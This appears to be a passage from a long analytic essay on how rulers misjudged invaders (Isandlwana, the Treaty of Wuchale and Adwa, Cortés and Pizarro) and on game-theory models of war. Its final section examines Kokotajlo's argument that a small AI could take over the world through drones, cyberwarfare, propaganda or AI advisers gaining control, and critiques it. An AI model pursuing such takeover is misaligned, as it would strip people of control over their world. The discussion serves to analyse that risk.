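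Cetshwayo understood what Britain was capable of but misjudged how it would respond to a humiliating defeat. His guess was reasonable. Two years later the Transvaal Boers rebelled, beat a British force at Majuba Hill and negotiated a peace that restored most of their independence, although Britain had a different government by then and the Boers were white.

### Ignorance, contempt and Frere's reasons

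Ignorance, meaning the lack of a fact that would have changed a decision, explains only part of what the British did. With a telegraph line, Hicks Beach might have learned of the ultimatum in time to forbid it. Chelmsford did not know where the main Zulu army was on 22 January, though better scouting could have found it.

His failure to fortify the camp, by contrast, came from contempt for the Zulu. He had the booklet on their tactics and the Boers' advice, but he discounted both because he did not believe that Africans with spears could get through the fire of regular infantry. More information of the same kind would hardly have helped. After Isandlwana, British commanders took care to fight from laagers or in squares.

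Frere's errors are harder to classify because they served his aims. He had staked a distinguished career on confederation, and Cope argues that he was so sure of his own honour that he had to deceive himself before he could deceive London. Bulwer, whose post was much closer to the border, had already sent him a better account of Zulu intentions. But Frere needed Cetshwayo to be an aggressor, so he treated Bulwer's letters as obstacles. The remedy would have been a superior able to stop him, or a rule against starting a war on his own judgment.

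Britain and the Zulu kingdom also had a real conflict of interest. The commission had settled the border, but the kingdom's independence remained a problem because confederation meant white control of the whole region, with African men working for wages instead of serving a king. The historian Jeff Guy, in an essay that South African History Online prints alongside Colenso's sermon, argues that Britain invaded to help capitalist production advance. Cope thinks this is too narrow, since officials took such progress for granted more than they worked for it, but he agrees that confederation had no place for an independent Zulu kingdom.

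This conflict made war likely at some point, but it doesn't explain why the war began in January 1879. The Zulu army had not attacked Natal in 35 years as its neighbour, and in December 1878 the British government wanted to wait. If Frere had shared Bulwer's views, there would very probably have been no war that January.

### Two versions of Article 17

In Ethiopia, the quarrel started with a treaty of friendship. Italy had occupied the Red Sea port of Massawa in 1885 and fought the emperor, Yohannes IV, as it pushed inland. Menelik, who ruled the southern kingdom of Shewa, stayed on good terms with the Italians because Yohannes was a rival to both. When Yohannes died in battle in March 1889, Menelik claimed the imperial throne, and on 2 May he signed the Treaty of Wuchale with Count Pietro Antonelli, Italy's envoy. The treaty recognised Italian possession of land in the north that became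 the colony of Eritrea. In return, Italy helped to arm Menelik, whom it would later fight. According to Zantana's *Treaty of Wuchale*, it promised him money, 30,000 muskets and 28 cannon, though the exact number of guns is uncertain.

Article 17 of the Treaty of Wuchale covered Ethiopia's relations with other governments. In the version in Amharic, the language of Menelik's court, he could use the Italian government's services for these relations. In the Italian version he "consents" to use them, which the Italian government interpreted as an obligation. That obligation would have placed him under Italy's protection. Article 19, in the University of Parma's *Treaty of Wuchale*, declares that the two versions agree perfectly and that both are official.

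In October 1889 Francesco Crispi, the Italian prime minister, notified the other European powers of the article, as the General Act of Berlin of 1885 required for new protectorates on the African coast. Early in 1890 Menelik seems to have understood what had happened. He had written to European rulers to announce his accession, and TheCollector's *Treaty of Wuchale* describes his shock when they replied that he should write through Italy.

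Rubenson blamed Antonelli in *The Protectorate Paragraph of the Wichale Treaty* (1964). Carlo Giglio replied in *Article 17 of the Treaty of Uccialli* (1965) that Crispi had created the problem. They were the two historians who argued most closely over the documents in the 1960s, and neither blamed a mistranslation, though popular accounts often do.

| Question | Rubenson | Giglio |
|---|---|---|
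| Did Menelik accept an obligation? | No | No, he refused one during the talks |
| Why did the Italian text contain one? | Antonelli wrote it into the draft and did not put it in the Amharic | Antonelli left his draft from Rome unchanged because he relied on the spoken agreement |
| Did Italy want a protectorate when it signed? | The Italian wording amounted to one | No, it wanted only more influence than other powers |
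| Did a protectorate ever exist? | Never | Yes, once other powers acknowledged Crispi's notice |

Both historians accept that the Amharic text recorded what Menelik had agreed to, so the discrepancy was not a simple translation error. Antonelli knew Amharic. By Giglio's own account, Antonelli had heard Menelik refuse the obligation and had permission from Rome to change or drop the article, yet he left the obligation in the Italian text, which he and Menelik then declared identical to the Amharic. As with the treaty texts of 1854, the versions differed on the most important point.

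The evidence is therefore strong that Antonelli knew what he was signing, but weaker that he was planning a protectorate. Giglio maintains that Crispi used the article against Antonelli's advice. Rubenson answered in *Professor Giglio, Antonelli and Article XVII of the Treaty of Wichalē* (1966) that Antonelli had created the trouble whether he meant to or not. There is less doubt about Crispi. In December 1890 he instructed Antonelli to get Menelik's explicit acceptance of Italian representation before settling any borders. He would hardly have needed this if he thought Menelik had already agreed.

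### Menelik's answer and Italy's estimates

Menelik replied in January 1891, after a long council with his chiefs, that Article 17 could stay as it stood in Amharic or both sides could cancel it without replacing it. Crispi's terms allowed neither, and the talks collapsed. In April Menelik wrote directly to the rulers of Europe, and in 1893 he denounced the whole treaty.

Menelik also kept buying weapons, mostly through the French port on the Gulf of Aden, and received some from Russia. By 1895 a large part of his army had modern rifles, and it had artillery too. European traders, diplomats and newspapers knew about these purchases, so the Italians could easily have learned of them.

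The Italians still expected a much smaller army than the one Menelik raised. Before the campaign, they generally estimated it at about 30,000 or 40,000 men, partly because Italy had spent years encouraging Ethiopia's regional rulers to oppose one another and expected many of them to stay at home or change sides. But Mengesha, the son of Yohannes and ruler of Tigray in the north, had submitted to Menelik in 1894. When Italian troops occupied much of Tigray the next year, they gave the other lords a reason to join Menelik.

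General Oreste Baratieri, the governor of Eritrea, had plenty of warning before the main battle. In December 1895 the Ethiopians destroyed an Italian force of about 2,000 men at Amba Alagi, and in January they forced the garrison of Mekelle to surrender. Menelik let that garrison leave with its weapons. By February Baratieri knew he was badly outnumbered, and for several weeks he stayed in a strong position and waited for the Ethiopians to attack.

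Baratieri's strategy of waiting was working better than he realized. Menelik had too many men to feed in a poor district and would probably have had to withdraw within days. But Baratieri was also running out of food, and Crispi had sent him a telegram comparing the campaign to a wasting disease. At the end of February Baratieri told his four brigade commanders he was thinking of retreating. They urged him to attack, saying a retreat would ruin the army's morale. Reports from spies also suggested that many of the Ethiopians were away looking for food. Rome had already appointed a general to replace Baratieri, though he may not have known it.

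### Adwa

Baratieri decided to advance at night to high ground near the town of Adwa, where the Ethiopians would have to attack him or withdraw. His brigades set out in separate columns with a poor sketch map. General Matteo Albertone's brigade went several miles too far, apparently because the map put one hill's name on another. At dawn on 1 March 1896 it faced the Ethiopian army alone. The Ethiopians overwhelmed it and then defeated the other brigades in turn.

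Estimates of the Italian force range from 14,500 to 17,800 men, many of them Eritreans, and those of the Ethiopian army from 73,000 to 100,000. About 6,000 men on the Italian side died and nearly 3,900 were captured, so Baratieri lost more than half his army in one morning. Between 3,900 and 7,000 Ethiopians died.

Like Cetshwayo, Menelik did not follow up his victory by invading his enemy's colony, but this time the losing side made peace. Crowds rioted in Italian cities and Crispi resigned. In October 1896 the Treaty of Addis Ababa cancelled the Treaty of Wuchale and recognised Ethiopia as independent, while Italy kept Eritrea. The following year Britain made its own treaty with Menelik. The British text, published by Britain's foreign ministry (the FCDO), gives him the title of emperor. In the original, the Amharic text was in a column beside it.

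Menelik was in a much stronger position than Cetshwayo had been. He held thousands of prisoners, could buy more rifles from Europe and still had an army several times the size of the one Italy had lost. Italy was also much poorer than Britain, and another campaign would have cost it far more than it could expect to gain.

### Where the Italian errors came from

Italian ignorance mattered most before the war. A careful government could have discovered the size of Menelik's army, the number of his rifles and the loyalty of the lords, and accurate figures would have made a protectorate look much more expensive. On the day of the battle, a better map would have kept Albertone's brigade near the others.

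By February 1896 Baratieri knew the main facts and rightly held back, until his officers and his prime minister pushed him to act. The officers knew about Amba Alagi but still thought that four brigades could advance against an army several times their size. Their confidence seems to have come more from contempt than from ignorance, although hunger and worry about morale also influenced them. Crispi's motives were closer to Frere's. He had built his policy on the protectorate and needed a success to show for it, and accurate reports from Eritrea made him more impatient rather than more cautious.

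Italy wanted control of Ethiopia's foreign relations and Menelik would not give it up, but this conflict of interest probably did not make war unavoidable. In January 1891 Menelik had offered to keep a friendly treaty without the obligation, or to drop the article. Five years later Italy accepted an independent Ethiopia and kept Eritrea, which is close to what it could have had by taking his offer. If Crispi had known in 1891 what Italy would lose in a war, he would have had good reason to accept. Cetshwayo had no similar offer to make, because Frere wanted to end his kingdom, not just win a clause in a treaty.

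## How explanations of conquest and misjudgment have changed since 1843

Isandlwana and Adwa shocked Europeans, who expected their armies to win such battles. Popular histories of the Spanish conquests had encouraged that expectation for decades. The American historian William Hickling Prescott published his *History of the Conquest of Mexico* in 1843 and a companion work on Peru in 1847. In his telling, a few bold captains overthrew two empires through courage, intelligence and better weapons. He worked from a large collection of documents copied for him in Spain, but conquistadors had written many of them to justify themselves or to ask the king for rewards.

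Dyck finds the same pattern in writers long after Prescott. They portray Europeans as the ones who act and Indigenous people as either barbarous enemies who never had a chance or victims of Spanish cruelty. Prescott himself was more careful than this tradition suggests. He wrote that Indians had in a sense conquered the Indian empire and that a united empire might have held out, though he credited Europeans with directing the conquest.

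The captains' later careers weaken the case that personal qualities explain the conquests. Hernando de Soto, who had shown off his horse to Atahualpa, landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men. He seized chiefs as Pizarro had seized Atahualpa and won most of his battles, but he died beside the Mississippi in 1542 without founding a colony. Pedro de Alvarado, whose men carried out the festival massacre in Tenochtitlan, became famous as the conqueror of Guatemala. Yet according to a recent history that Dyck reviews, he spent only about six and a half years there between 1523 and 1541, and his brother Jorge brought more of the country under Spanish control. Stefan Rinke considers even Cortés a typical minor nobleman trying to make his way in the Americas. If Rinke is right, Cortés's personal qualities can't explain why he succeeded where similar men failed.

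### Geography, germs and ships

In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the biologist Jared Diamond asked why Atahualpa had not crossed the ocean and captured the king of Spain. His answer begins with wild plants, as Townsend explains in *Burying the White Gods*. Giving up hunting and gathering is risky, and people do it only when the available crops can feed them well. The Fertile Crescent of the Middle East had wheat and peas, which are rich in protein, and these crops spread easily east and west across Eurasia through similar climates. The wild ancestor of maize had tiny bunches of seeds, and turning it into a useful crop took thousands of years. Eurasians therefore had a long head start in building the dense, settled societies that produce metal tools and ocean-going ships. Diamond also argued that living close to livestock had given Eurasians epidemic diseases and some resistance to them.

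Diamond's theory accounts for a large difference in technology without appealing to differences in intelligence. It explains changes over ten thousand years much better than it explains the two days at Cajamarca, because Atahualpa could have destroyed Pizarro's 168 men in a mountain pass regardless of which crops his ancestors had grown. Diamond recognized this problem and suggested that writing had given the Spaniards a store of knowledge about how other peoples behaved. This suggestion has some merit, although Pizarro himself could not read.

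Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, after Moctezuma had let Cortés into Tenochtitlan, so it helps to explain the city's fall but not how the Spaniards got in. In Peru an epidemic probably arrived before the Spaniards and may have set off the Inca civil war. Townsend doubts that disease decided the war in Mexico, because it weakened the Spaniards' allies as well as the Mexica. But smallpox killed Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahuac, within months after he drove the Spaniards out.

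Townsend puts technology at the centre of her explanation, and she means much more than guns. Mexica archers could shoot six times as fast as Spanish gunners, but their arrows rarely got through metal armour. Three horsemen could rescue a losing fight or raid a market for food. Cortés recorded only one Spaniard killed in the first several weeks of his campaign after the retreat to Tlaxcala. Ships kept arriving, so by 28 April 1521 he had 86 horsemen, 118 crossbowmen and gunners, about 700 other foot soldiers and 18 cannon.

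She also counts printing. Europeans had been reading printed reports about the Americas for years before Cortés sailed. In 1520, the year before Tenochtitlan fell, the German artist Albrecht Dürer admired Mexica goldwork and other treasures in the town hall at Brussels, while the Mexica were still working out what to call the newcomers.

Townsend concludes that Cortés, or some expedition soon after his, was bound to win. She supports this by listing other European victories against large numbers, including De Soto's over the peoples of what is now Alabama. But De Soto is a poor example, since he won battles without conquering anyone. Her evidence shows that the Spaniards had an enormous advantage on open ground and could replace their losses. That makes eventual Spanish control of central Mexico likely, but her word, "inevitable", is too strong.

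### Who did the fighting

From the 1970s James Lockhart and others studied records that Indigenous people had written in their own languages. In the 1990s this work led to the New Conquest History, which gives much more attention to Indigenous fighters and to regions outside the two famous capitals. In its best-known book, *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Restall describes the conquistadors as free agents rather than royal soldiers, and points out that many of the people who fought beside them were Black Africans or, far more often, Indigenous.

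Dyck reviewed eight books in 2024, including a new edition of Restall's, and found this approach in most of them. He thinks historians spent centuries asking a misleading question, how a few Spaniards beat huge empires, and that the better question is how such mixed coalitions formed. In Guatemala, for example, Tlaxcalans and other Nahuas far outnumbered the Spaniards they came with. Pictures in Diego Muñoz Camargo's 1585 history of Tlaxcala show the fighting in Guatemala from the Tlaxcalan side. The scenes reproduced in the book on Guatemala usually show a single Spaniard on horseback among crowds of Indigenous warriors.

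The evidence for the allies' numbers is very good, but numbers do not explain why the coalition succeeded when it did. Tlaxcala had hated the Mexica for generations and been unable to defeat them, yet it defeated them within two years of Cortés's arrival. Townsend argues that Spanish technology held the coalition together. In her view, a few hundred Spaniards could not have won without thousands of Indigenous soldiers, who would not have stayed without the Spaniards' weapons and ships. The explanations based on allies and on technology are therefore more compatible than their supporters sometimes imply.

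The allies also had less control over the results than their contributions suggest. The Kaqchikel Maya, for reasons of their own, helped Alvarado against their K'iche' neighbours. They then rose against him, and one of their kings led a second revolt between 1533 and 1535, but they could not make the Spaniards leave.

### Sharman and the wider world

In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman disputed many historians' view that constant war at home gave Europeans the drilled infantry, artillery and strong fortresses that won them empires abroad. He pointed out that Europeans seldom took such armies overseas before the late eighteenth century. They sent small expeditions, often private ones, and in Asia and Africa they mostly held ports and sea routes because powerful rulers on land tolerated them.

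When Europeans fought those rulers, they often lost. The Chinese commander Zheng Chenggong took Taiwan from the Dutch in 1662. The English East India Company went to war with the Mughal empire in 1686 and ended up asking for pardon and paying a fine. In 1698 Omani forces captured Fort Jesus, the main Portuguese stronghold in East Africa.

This is strong evidence against a general European superiority before the industrial age, but weaker evidence about Mexico and Peru, because Sharman's victorious Asian and African powers had steel, guns or horses and had long lived with Eurasian diseases. The comparison suggests that the gap between Eurasia and the Americas mattered more in 1519 than anything special about Europe. However, Europeans had ships that could cross oceans, so they could lose a battle abroad without putting their own cities at risk. By the time of the Opium War they also had steamships,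 and the balance of power in Asia had changed.

### Two better-informed rulers

Misperception is hard to separate from these other causes, because ships and printing gave the Spaniards knowledge as well as soldiers, and the Mexica knew little about Spain largely because they could not sail there. One way to judge how much misperception contributed is to imagine each ruler with accurate information and everything else unchanged.

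Suppose Moctezuma had known in the spring of 1519 that Cortés had only a few hundred men and had broken with his own governor. Suppose he had also known that horses and armour made the Spaniards very hard to beat on open ground, that Tlaxcala would join them, and that more ships would come. His best move would have been to make peace with Tlaxcala before Cortés got there, perhaps by lifting his blockade. He could then have cut off the Spaniards' food and attacked them in narrow places. According to Townsend, Indigenous fighters did ambush and kill more than forty Spaniards in gorges at least twice.

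Accurate information would not have solved Moctezuma's political problem. A sudden concession to Tlaxcala might have encouraged his subjects to rebel, the same danger he feared from a costly battle. He could probably still have destroyed Cortés's expedition, but Spanish interest in the mainland would have remained. Expeditions had left Cuba for the mainland in 1517, 1518 and 1519, and Narváez's larger fleet came in 1520, bringing smallpox. Cortés had also sent a ship to Spain with treasure before he marched inland. The next Spanish force would therefore have arrived within about a year, with a good idea of the wealth it could seize.

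Some historians have imagined the Mexica staying independent for longer. One, quoted by Townsend, suggested that with better luck they might have modernised as Japan did after 1868. Townsend finds this unbelievable, and for the 1520s she is surely right, since Japan already had ironworking and could buy steamships from countries that competed to sell them. But even a delay would have been of some benefit to the Mexica. The last independent Maya kingdom, in the forests of northern Guatemala, held out until 1697. Central Mexico was richer and easier to reach, so a delay of years or perhaps decades seems more plausible than one of nearly two centuries.

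In Peru, accurate information would have made more difference. Atahualpa had an army in the field, the Spaniards' route ran through many narrow passes, and no rival was close enough to exploit a short fight. If he had known what horsemen could do in a walled square, or that Pizarro meant to capture him, he could have blocked the road and rolled boulders onto the column, as Quizo Yupanqui did to Spanish columns in 1536. Pizarro's 168 men would almost certainly have died or turned back.

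Another expedition would probably have followed here too. Pizarro had a royal licence, and his partner Diego de Almagro was gathering more men. In 1534 Alvarado landed in what is now Ecuador with several hundred Spaniards and a large number of Indigenous people he had forced to come. Many of them froze to death in the high passes, and when he came down from the mountains he found that Almagro had already founded a Spanish town there. Alvarado sold his ships and went back to Guatemala. He had been planning a Pacific voyage anyway, but news of gold drew him to Peru, and without Atahualpa's ransom there would have been much less gold to report.

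A later expedition would also have met an Inca ruler who had beaten Spaniards once and kept his army. Manco's successors, in a far worse position, remained independent in Vilcabamba until 1572. This suggests that Atahualpa's misperception harmed him more than Moctezuma's did, but it doesn't show that the Incas would have kept their empire, because disease would have gone on killing people and Huascar's supporters would still have wanted help against Atahualpa. Weapons, disease and allies made Spanish rule likely in both places in the long run, but the ruler's beliefs strongly affected when it came and on what terms, especially in Peru.

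### The expeditions people forget

The Spanish expeditions to Mexico and Peru are famous because they succeeded. Anyone who studies only those two will tend to treat whatever the Spaniards did as a cause of victory. Correcting for this selection effect requires looking at ventures that began in a similar way and failed.

Narváez, whom Cortés had beaten in 1520, led an expedition to Florida in 1528. He landed about 400 men near Tampa Bay, sent his ships along the coast to look for a harbour, and marched inland with 300 of the men towards Apalachee, a province where he had heard there was gold. Apalachee had maize and skilled archers but no treasury worth a ransom, and Narváez had no strong local ally. The ships never found him again. His men ate their horses, melted down their stirrups and spurs for nails, and built five boats, most of which the sea destroyed. Four of the 300 reached Spanish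 Mexico in 1536. Narváez had the same kinds of weapons as Cortés and more men than Pizarro, but nobody to supply or reinforce him.

The Portuguese on the Chinese coast faced a much stronger host. A squadron brought an envoy, Tomé Pires, to Canton in 1517 and fired its guns in salute, which offended the officials there. Two years later another captain built a fort on an island at the river's mouth and executed a sailor, as though the place belonged to Portugal. The court also heard from the exiled ruler of Malacca, a port that had sent tribute to China until the Portuguese seized it in 1511. In 1521 the court rejected the embassy and ordered the Portuguese out. A Chinese fleet drove off their ships that year and defeated another squadron in 1522, whose commander had hoped to make peace.

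Unlike Moctezuma, China had a witness who knew what the Portuguese had done elsewhere. It also had cannon and war fleets, and its officials soon had Portuguese guns copied. Two Portuguese prisoners in Canton smuggled out letters claiming that a few thousand men could conquer the city. If Portugal had tried and somehow succeeded, those letters would now look like excellent intelligence. Instead the Portuguese came back as traders, and in the 1550s Chinese officials let them settle at Macao.

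In Virginia, the Spaniards' interpreter knew them from long experience. According to the New York Review of Books, a Spanish captain took Paquiquineo, a chief's son from the Chesapeake Bay, to Madrid in 1560. Paquiquineo told Philip II that he did not want to serve as a mediator for Spain, and the king agreed to let him go home. Delays kept him in Mexico City for years, where he learned Nahuatl and watched the Crown break its agreement with the defeated Mexica and then crush their protests. In 1570 he went home as translator for a Jesuit mission. Early in 1571, after the ships had left, he led an attack that killed all but one of the Europeans.

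Paquiquineo was close to the correctly informed ruler described in the counterfactuals. He knew the Spaniards could not be trusted to keep an agreement, and he struck while they were few and had no ships. According to the same review, Philip responded by cancelling further exploration of the eastern seaboard. Spanish soldiers returned in 1572 to take revenge, but Spain founded no colony there. The next Europeans to settle on the bay were the English, at Jamestown in 1607.

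These failures help show what made Mexico and Peru unusual. Both had rich, centralised empires with discontented subjects, and the invaders could bring in more men. The failures also show that sponsors eventually give up. This matters because a host with a 90 percent chance of defeating each expedition has only about a 35 percent chance of defeating all ten if ten come. A host who makes the first attempt costly and unprofitable may face fewer.

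### Can both sides be confident?

Historians ask why particular sides misjudged each other, while political scientists have asked whether shared overconfidence can cause a war at all if both sides are rational. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength, so that each expects to gain more by fighting than the other will concede. A disagreement that large eliminates the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to war.

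*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) challenged this argument with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins 1, the lower loses 1, and each player pays a fee of less than a sixth. If either refuses, both get nothing. Alice might think a 4 is good enough to play, since it beats three of Bob's six possible numbers and loses to only two.

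But Bob reasons the same way and will not play with a 3 or less. If he agrees to play, a 4 cannot beat him, so Alice should refuse with a 4. Bob should too, which leaves only 5s and 6s, and a 5 can only tie or lose against those. Each player therefore agrees only with a 6. But two 6s would tie, and both players would pay the fee for nothing, so neither ever plays. A rational player treats the other side's willingness to fight as evidence that it is strong.

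The general proof is short. Take all the situations in which war happens. If both sides choose war, each must expect its chance of winning, minus its costs, to be at least as good as its share of a peaceful settlement. Add the two sides together. Their chances of winning sum to 1, and so do their shares of the settlement, which gives

1 − (the two sides' costs) ≥ 1.

If war brings any losses, two sides cannot end up fighting just because each is optimistic about its chances. Fey and Ramsay show that this result holds even if leaders ignore some unwelcome news. It requires that both sides start with the same prior beliefs, both know when war is about to happen, and either can choose a settlement instead.

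Slantchev and Tarar reject the last condition because it lets one side impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. In their model, a satisfied state makes an offer to a dissatisfied challenger, and war follows if the challenger refuses. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. A strong challenger would win 70 percent of the time and needs an offer of 60, while a weak one would win 40 percent of the time and needs only 30. The satisfied state does better to offer 30 if it thinks the chance of a strong challenger is below 60 percent, but a strong challenger will refuse that offer and fight. Slantchev and Tarar call this mutual optimism, since war happens only when the satisfied state is confident and the challenger is strong.

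Fey and Ramsay object that in models of this kind, the challenger's refusal shows the satisfied state that its opponent is strong. The satisfied state would now like to offer 60, and the two could still avoid the war if they had a hotline. Slantchev and Tarar reply that with three or more types of challenger, a refusal may leave the satisfied state confident enough to make another offer that is too low. They also show that if the satisfied state could always stop a war by reopening talks, it would never need to concede anything.

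The two sides were partly arguing about a definition. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, object that the satisfied state in this model has no private information about its own strength and is optimistic only about whether its offer will succeed. When they give both sides private information and let either start a war, they find that war can occur without mutual optimism, and mutual optimism without war. They compare this to an office shared by two students: if the light is on when both are in, but also when only one is, the presence of both doesn't explain the light. This is a good objection to treating mutual optimism as the cause of every such war, but overconfidence on both sides may still make some wars more likely.

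Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, found another reason both sides can remain confident. A state may fight because it cares strongly about the issue, even if it expects to lose, so its enemy cannot tell whether its eagerness to fight comes from good intelligence or from determination. Debs argues that in 1914 Russian leaders doubted they would win but preferred war anyway, so Germany had no reason to lose confidence when Russia mobilised.

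An earlier and simpler solution was to let the two sides start with different priors. Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, modelled a war as a series of battles between nations that begin with different beliefs about who would eventually win. They found that another armed conflict is less likely after a long war than after a short one, which makes sense if fighting teaches both sides about their strength. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, objected that explaining a war by different priors is like saying that nations fight because they like to. They argued that if the priors come from education, culture or experience, a theorist should treat those as information and explain how they led to different conclusions.

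They also showed that common priors allow more disagreement than people expect. For example, there could be six equally likely situations, numbered 1 to 6, with country A winning a war against country B only in 1 or 2. A's information narrows the possibilities to 2, 5 and 6, and B's narrows them to 2, 3 and 5, so both give A one chance in three. Then both learn that situation 3 is false. A's estimate does not change, but B's rises to one in two. They now disagree, even though both learned the same fact and reasoned correctly. In *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”*, Smith and Stam (2006) replied that different priors were still useful for studying how rational opponents settle a disagreement by fighting.

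Smith and Stam's starting point suits strangers better than Fey and Ramsay's, because strangers have no shared past. Fey and Ramsay's theorem also leaves out surprise attacks, so it does not apply to Cholula or to Cajamarca, where Atahualpa had not agreed to a battle.

The war of 1879 is a closer fit, because Lord Chelmsford and Cetshwayo both wanted a battle in the open. By the logic of the dice game, each should have wondered why the other wanted one. Chelmsford thought so little of the Zulu army that its willingness to attack did not worry him. He could also have attributed it to desperation, as Debs's argument would suggest, since the British ultimatum had left Cetshwayo little to lose by fighting.

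### Two games at once

All these models assume that both sides know which game they are playing, even if they don't know each other's strength. In 1977 the British researcher Peter Bennett proposed dropping that assumption. He used the word "hypergame" for a situation in which each side has its own view of who the players are, what they can do and what they want, and chooses sensibly given that view.

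For example, the host chooses whether to admit the stranger at the gate, and the stranger then chooses whether to trade or to seize the host. Each cell gives the host's payoff and then the stranger's.

| | Stranger trades | Stranger seizes the host |
|---|---|---|
| Host admits him, as the host sees it | 10, 10 | −5, −100 |
| Host admits him, as the stranger sees it | 10, 10 | −100, 50 |
| Host turns him away, as both see it | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

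The host believes his guards would kill anyone who attacked him. In his version of the game, the stranger would lose 100 by attacking, so the host expects a sensible stranger to trade and opens the gate expecting to gain 10. The stranger believes a sudden attack would succeed. In his version, he would gain 50 by seizing the host and only 10 by trading, so he attacks. If the stranger's version is correct, the host loses 100, even though both reasoned soundly from what they believed.

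In the earlier calculation, the host estimated the chance that the stranger was hostile separately from the harm he could do. Here the mistake about capabilities produces the mistake about intentions. The host believes an attack would be suicidal, so he concludes that the stranger is peaceful. Watching the stranger's manners more closely will not correct this, and a stranger who knows what the host believes can make the mistake worse by acting weak. If the host had never thought of a guest seizing him, his version would lack the right-hand column, which is the unawareness that Halpern and Rêgo describe.

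The table fits Cajamarca fairly well. Atahualpa had heard that 200 men could defeat the Spaniards, and he would have found it hard to believe that 168 of them would attack him beside his own army. The table fits Tenochtitlan badly, because Moctezuma could not turn Cortés away without loss, and the bottom row of his table would have held a large one.

A hypergame is only as reliable as the evidence for what each side believed. An analyst who knows the outcome can always invent beliefs that make a disastrous choice look reasonable. The main evidence for Atahualpa's beliefs is what Hernando Pizarro, his captor's brother, reported him as saying.

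## Conquest as an analogy in arguments about AI, 2018–2026

Most writers who use the conquistadors in arguments about AI compare humanity to the Mexica or the Incas and AI to the Spaniards. They want to know whether people could lose control of the world to machines that start with few resources. A good account of how 168 Spaniards captured the Inca emperor might help answer that question but be useless for the separate question of how two AI powers would deal with each other at a first meeting, whether those powers were states armed with AI or AI systems bargaining for themselves.

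### Kissinger and the Incas

In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, a 2018 essay for The Atlantic, former American secretary of state Henry Kissinger recalls a conference session on AI where he heard about a program that had taught itself the board game Go by playing against itself. He wondered what would happen if machines gained knowledge in their own ways and used it for ends that people had no category for. He asked whether humanity might "go the way of the Incas", who had faced a Spanish culture they found incomprehensible and even awe-inspiring.

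Kissinger mentions the Incas in one sentence of a long essay. He mainly fears that AI will reach good answers without being able to explain them, and that people will gradually become unable to understand their world.

The Incas are a poor example of what worried Kissinger, because within four years they knew what the Spaniards wanted and how to fight them. By then, however, it was too late to drive them out. Lockhart's "double mistaken identity" is a closer match, since neither the Nahuas nor the Spanish officials noticed that they were misreading each other.

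### Kokotajlo's argument

Daniel Kokotajlo worked the comparison out at length in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), written for AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop. He thought the conquistadors were a counterexample to a claim he had heard from people he respected, that one actor could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined. On that view, the great powers would crush a rogue AI unless it had something like a swarm of self-replicating robots.

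He added a third conqueror to Cortés and Pizarro, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque. In 1506, only eight years after Portuguese ships first reached the Indian Ocean, Afonso helped his king plan to seize its key ports and shut everyone else out of its trade. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannon. But he took Goa, on the west coast of India, in 1510, and Malacca, which controlled the main sea route to China, in 1511.

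Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world despite four disadvantages:

- It has only a tiny fraction of the world's resources.
- Its technology and its strategic and diplomatic skill are better than its opponents', but not by much.
- It knows very little about the region when it starts.
- Its members are fighting among themselves.

Kokotajlo did not think technology alone could explain the conquests. If Cortés had given his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left, Kokotajlo doubted that they would have taken over Mexico, although they knew the country far better than Cortés did. He also thought it unlikely that one corner of Europe had produced so many naturally gifted commanders at once. He guessed that the conquerors had the advantage of practice. The Portuguese had spent about a century seizing ports and building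 forts around Africa, the Spaniards had conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The people they attacked had never dealt with anything similar.

Kokotajlo therefore argued that an AI might take over without any new physical technology, perhaps by using better software for drones, missile defence, cyberwarfare and propaganda. He also suggested that the conflict might be between groups of humans rather than between humans and robots. One group with AI advisers could defeat the others, and the advisers might be in charge by the end. An AI that began with little knowledge could learn quickly, and several AIs might take over while still competing with one another, much as the conquistadors had. He concluded that takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances was less implausible than many people thought.

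Kokotajlo attributes the conquerors' skill to practice. He accepts that no AI would have practice at taking over the world, but supposes that greater intelligence might make up for this. The history of the conquests cannot support that idea, because he doesn't claim that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the Mexica.

### How big was the advantage?

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
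| European soldiers at first | about 500 | 168 | usually about 1,000 |
| Did opponents have steel, horses and guns? | No | No | Yes |
| Epidemic or civil war? | Smallpox from 1520 | Both | Neither, according to Kokotajlo |
| What he took | The Mexica capital and its empire | The Inca empire, with a long resistance | Several ports |

Comparing the three cases weakens Kokotajlo's claim that a modest advantage was enough. Cortés and Pizarro, who brought down empires, had weapons and animals that their opponents had never seen, while Afonso, whose advantage was modest, captured only ports.

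Afonso also achieved less than Kokotajlo credits him with. Kokotajlo writes that he had completed his plan by 1513, but that year Afonso attacked Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, and failed. He did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. Spices kept reaching the Mediterranean through the Red Sea, and that trade was thriving again by the middle of the century. In the discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people write about AI risk, one reader argued that Portuguese sailing technology mattered more than Kokotajlo allowed. Merchants in the Indian Ocean sailed with the seasonal winds on predictable yearly circuits.

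Another reader objected that the gap in the Americas had been enormous, and quoted a military historian who put Indigenous weapons thousands of years behind those of Eurasia. Kokotajlo answered a similar objection by saying he meant that the advantage looked small on paper, since both armies were mostly men on foot with shields and neither had machine guns. He suggested that an army with AI-designed drones might also look ordinary on paper and then win easily.

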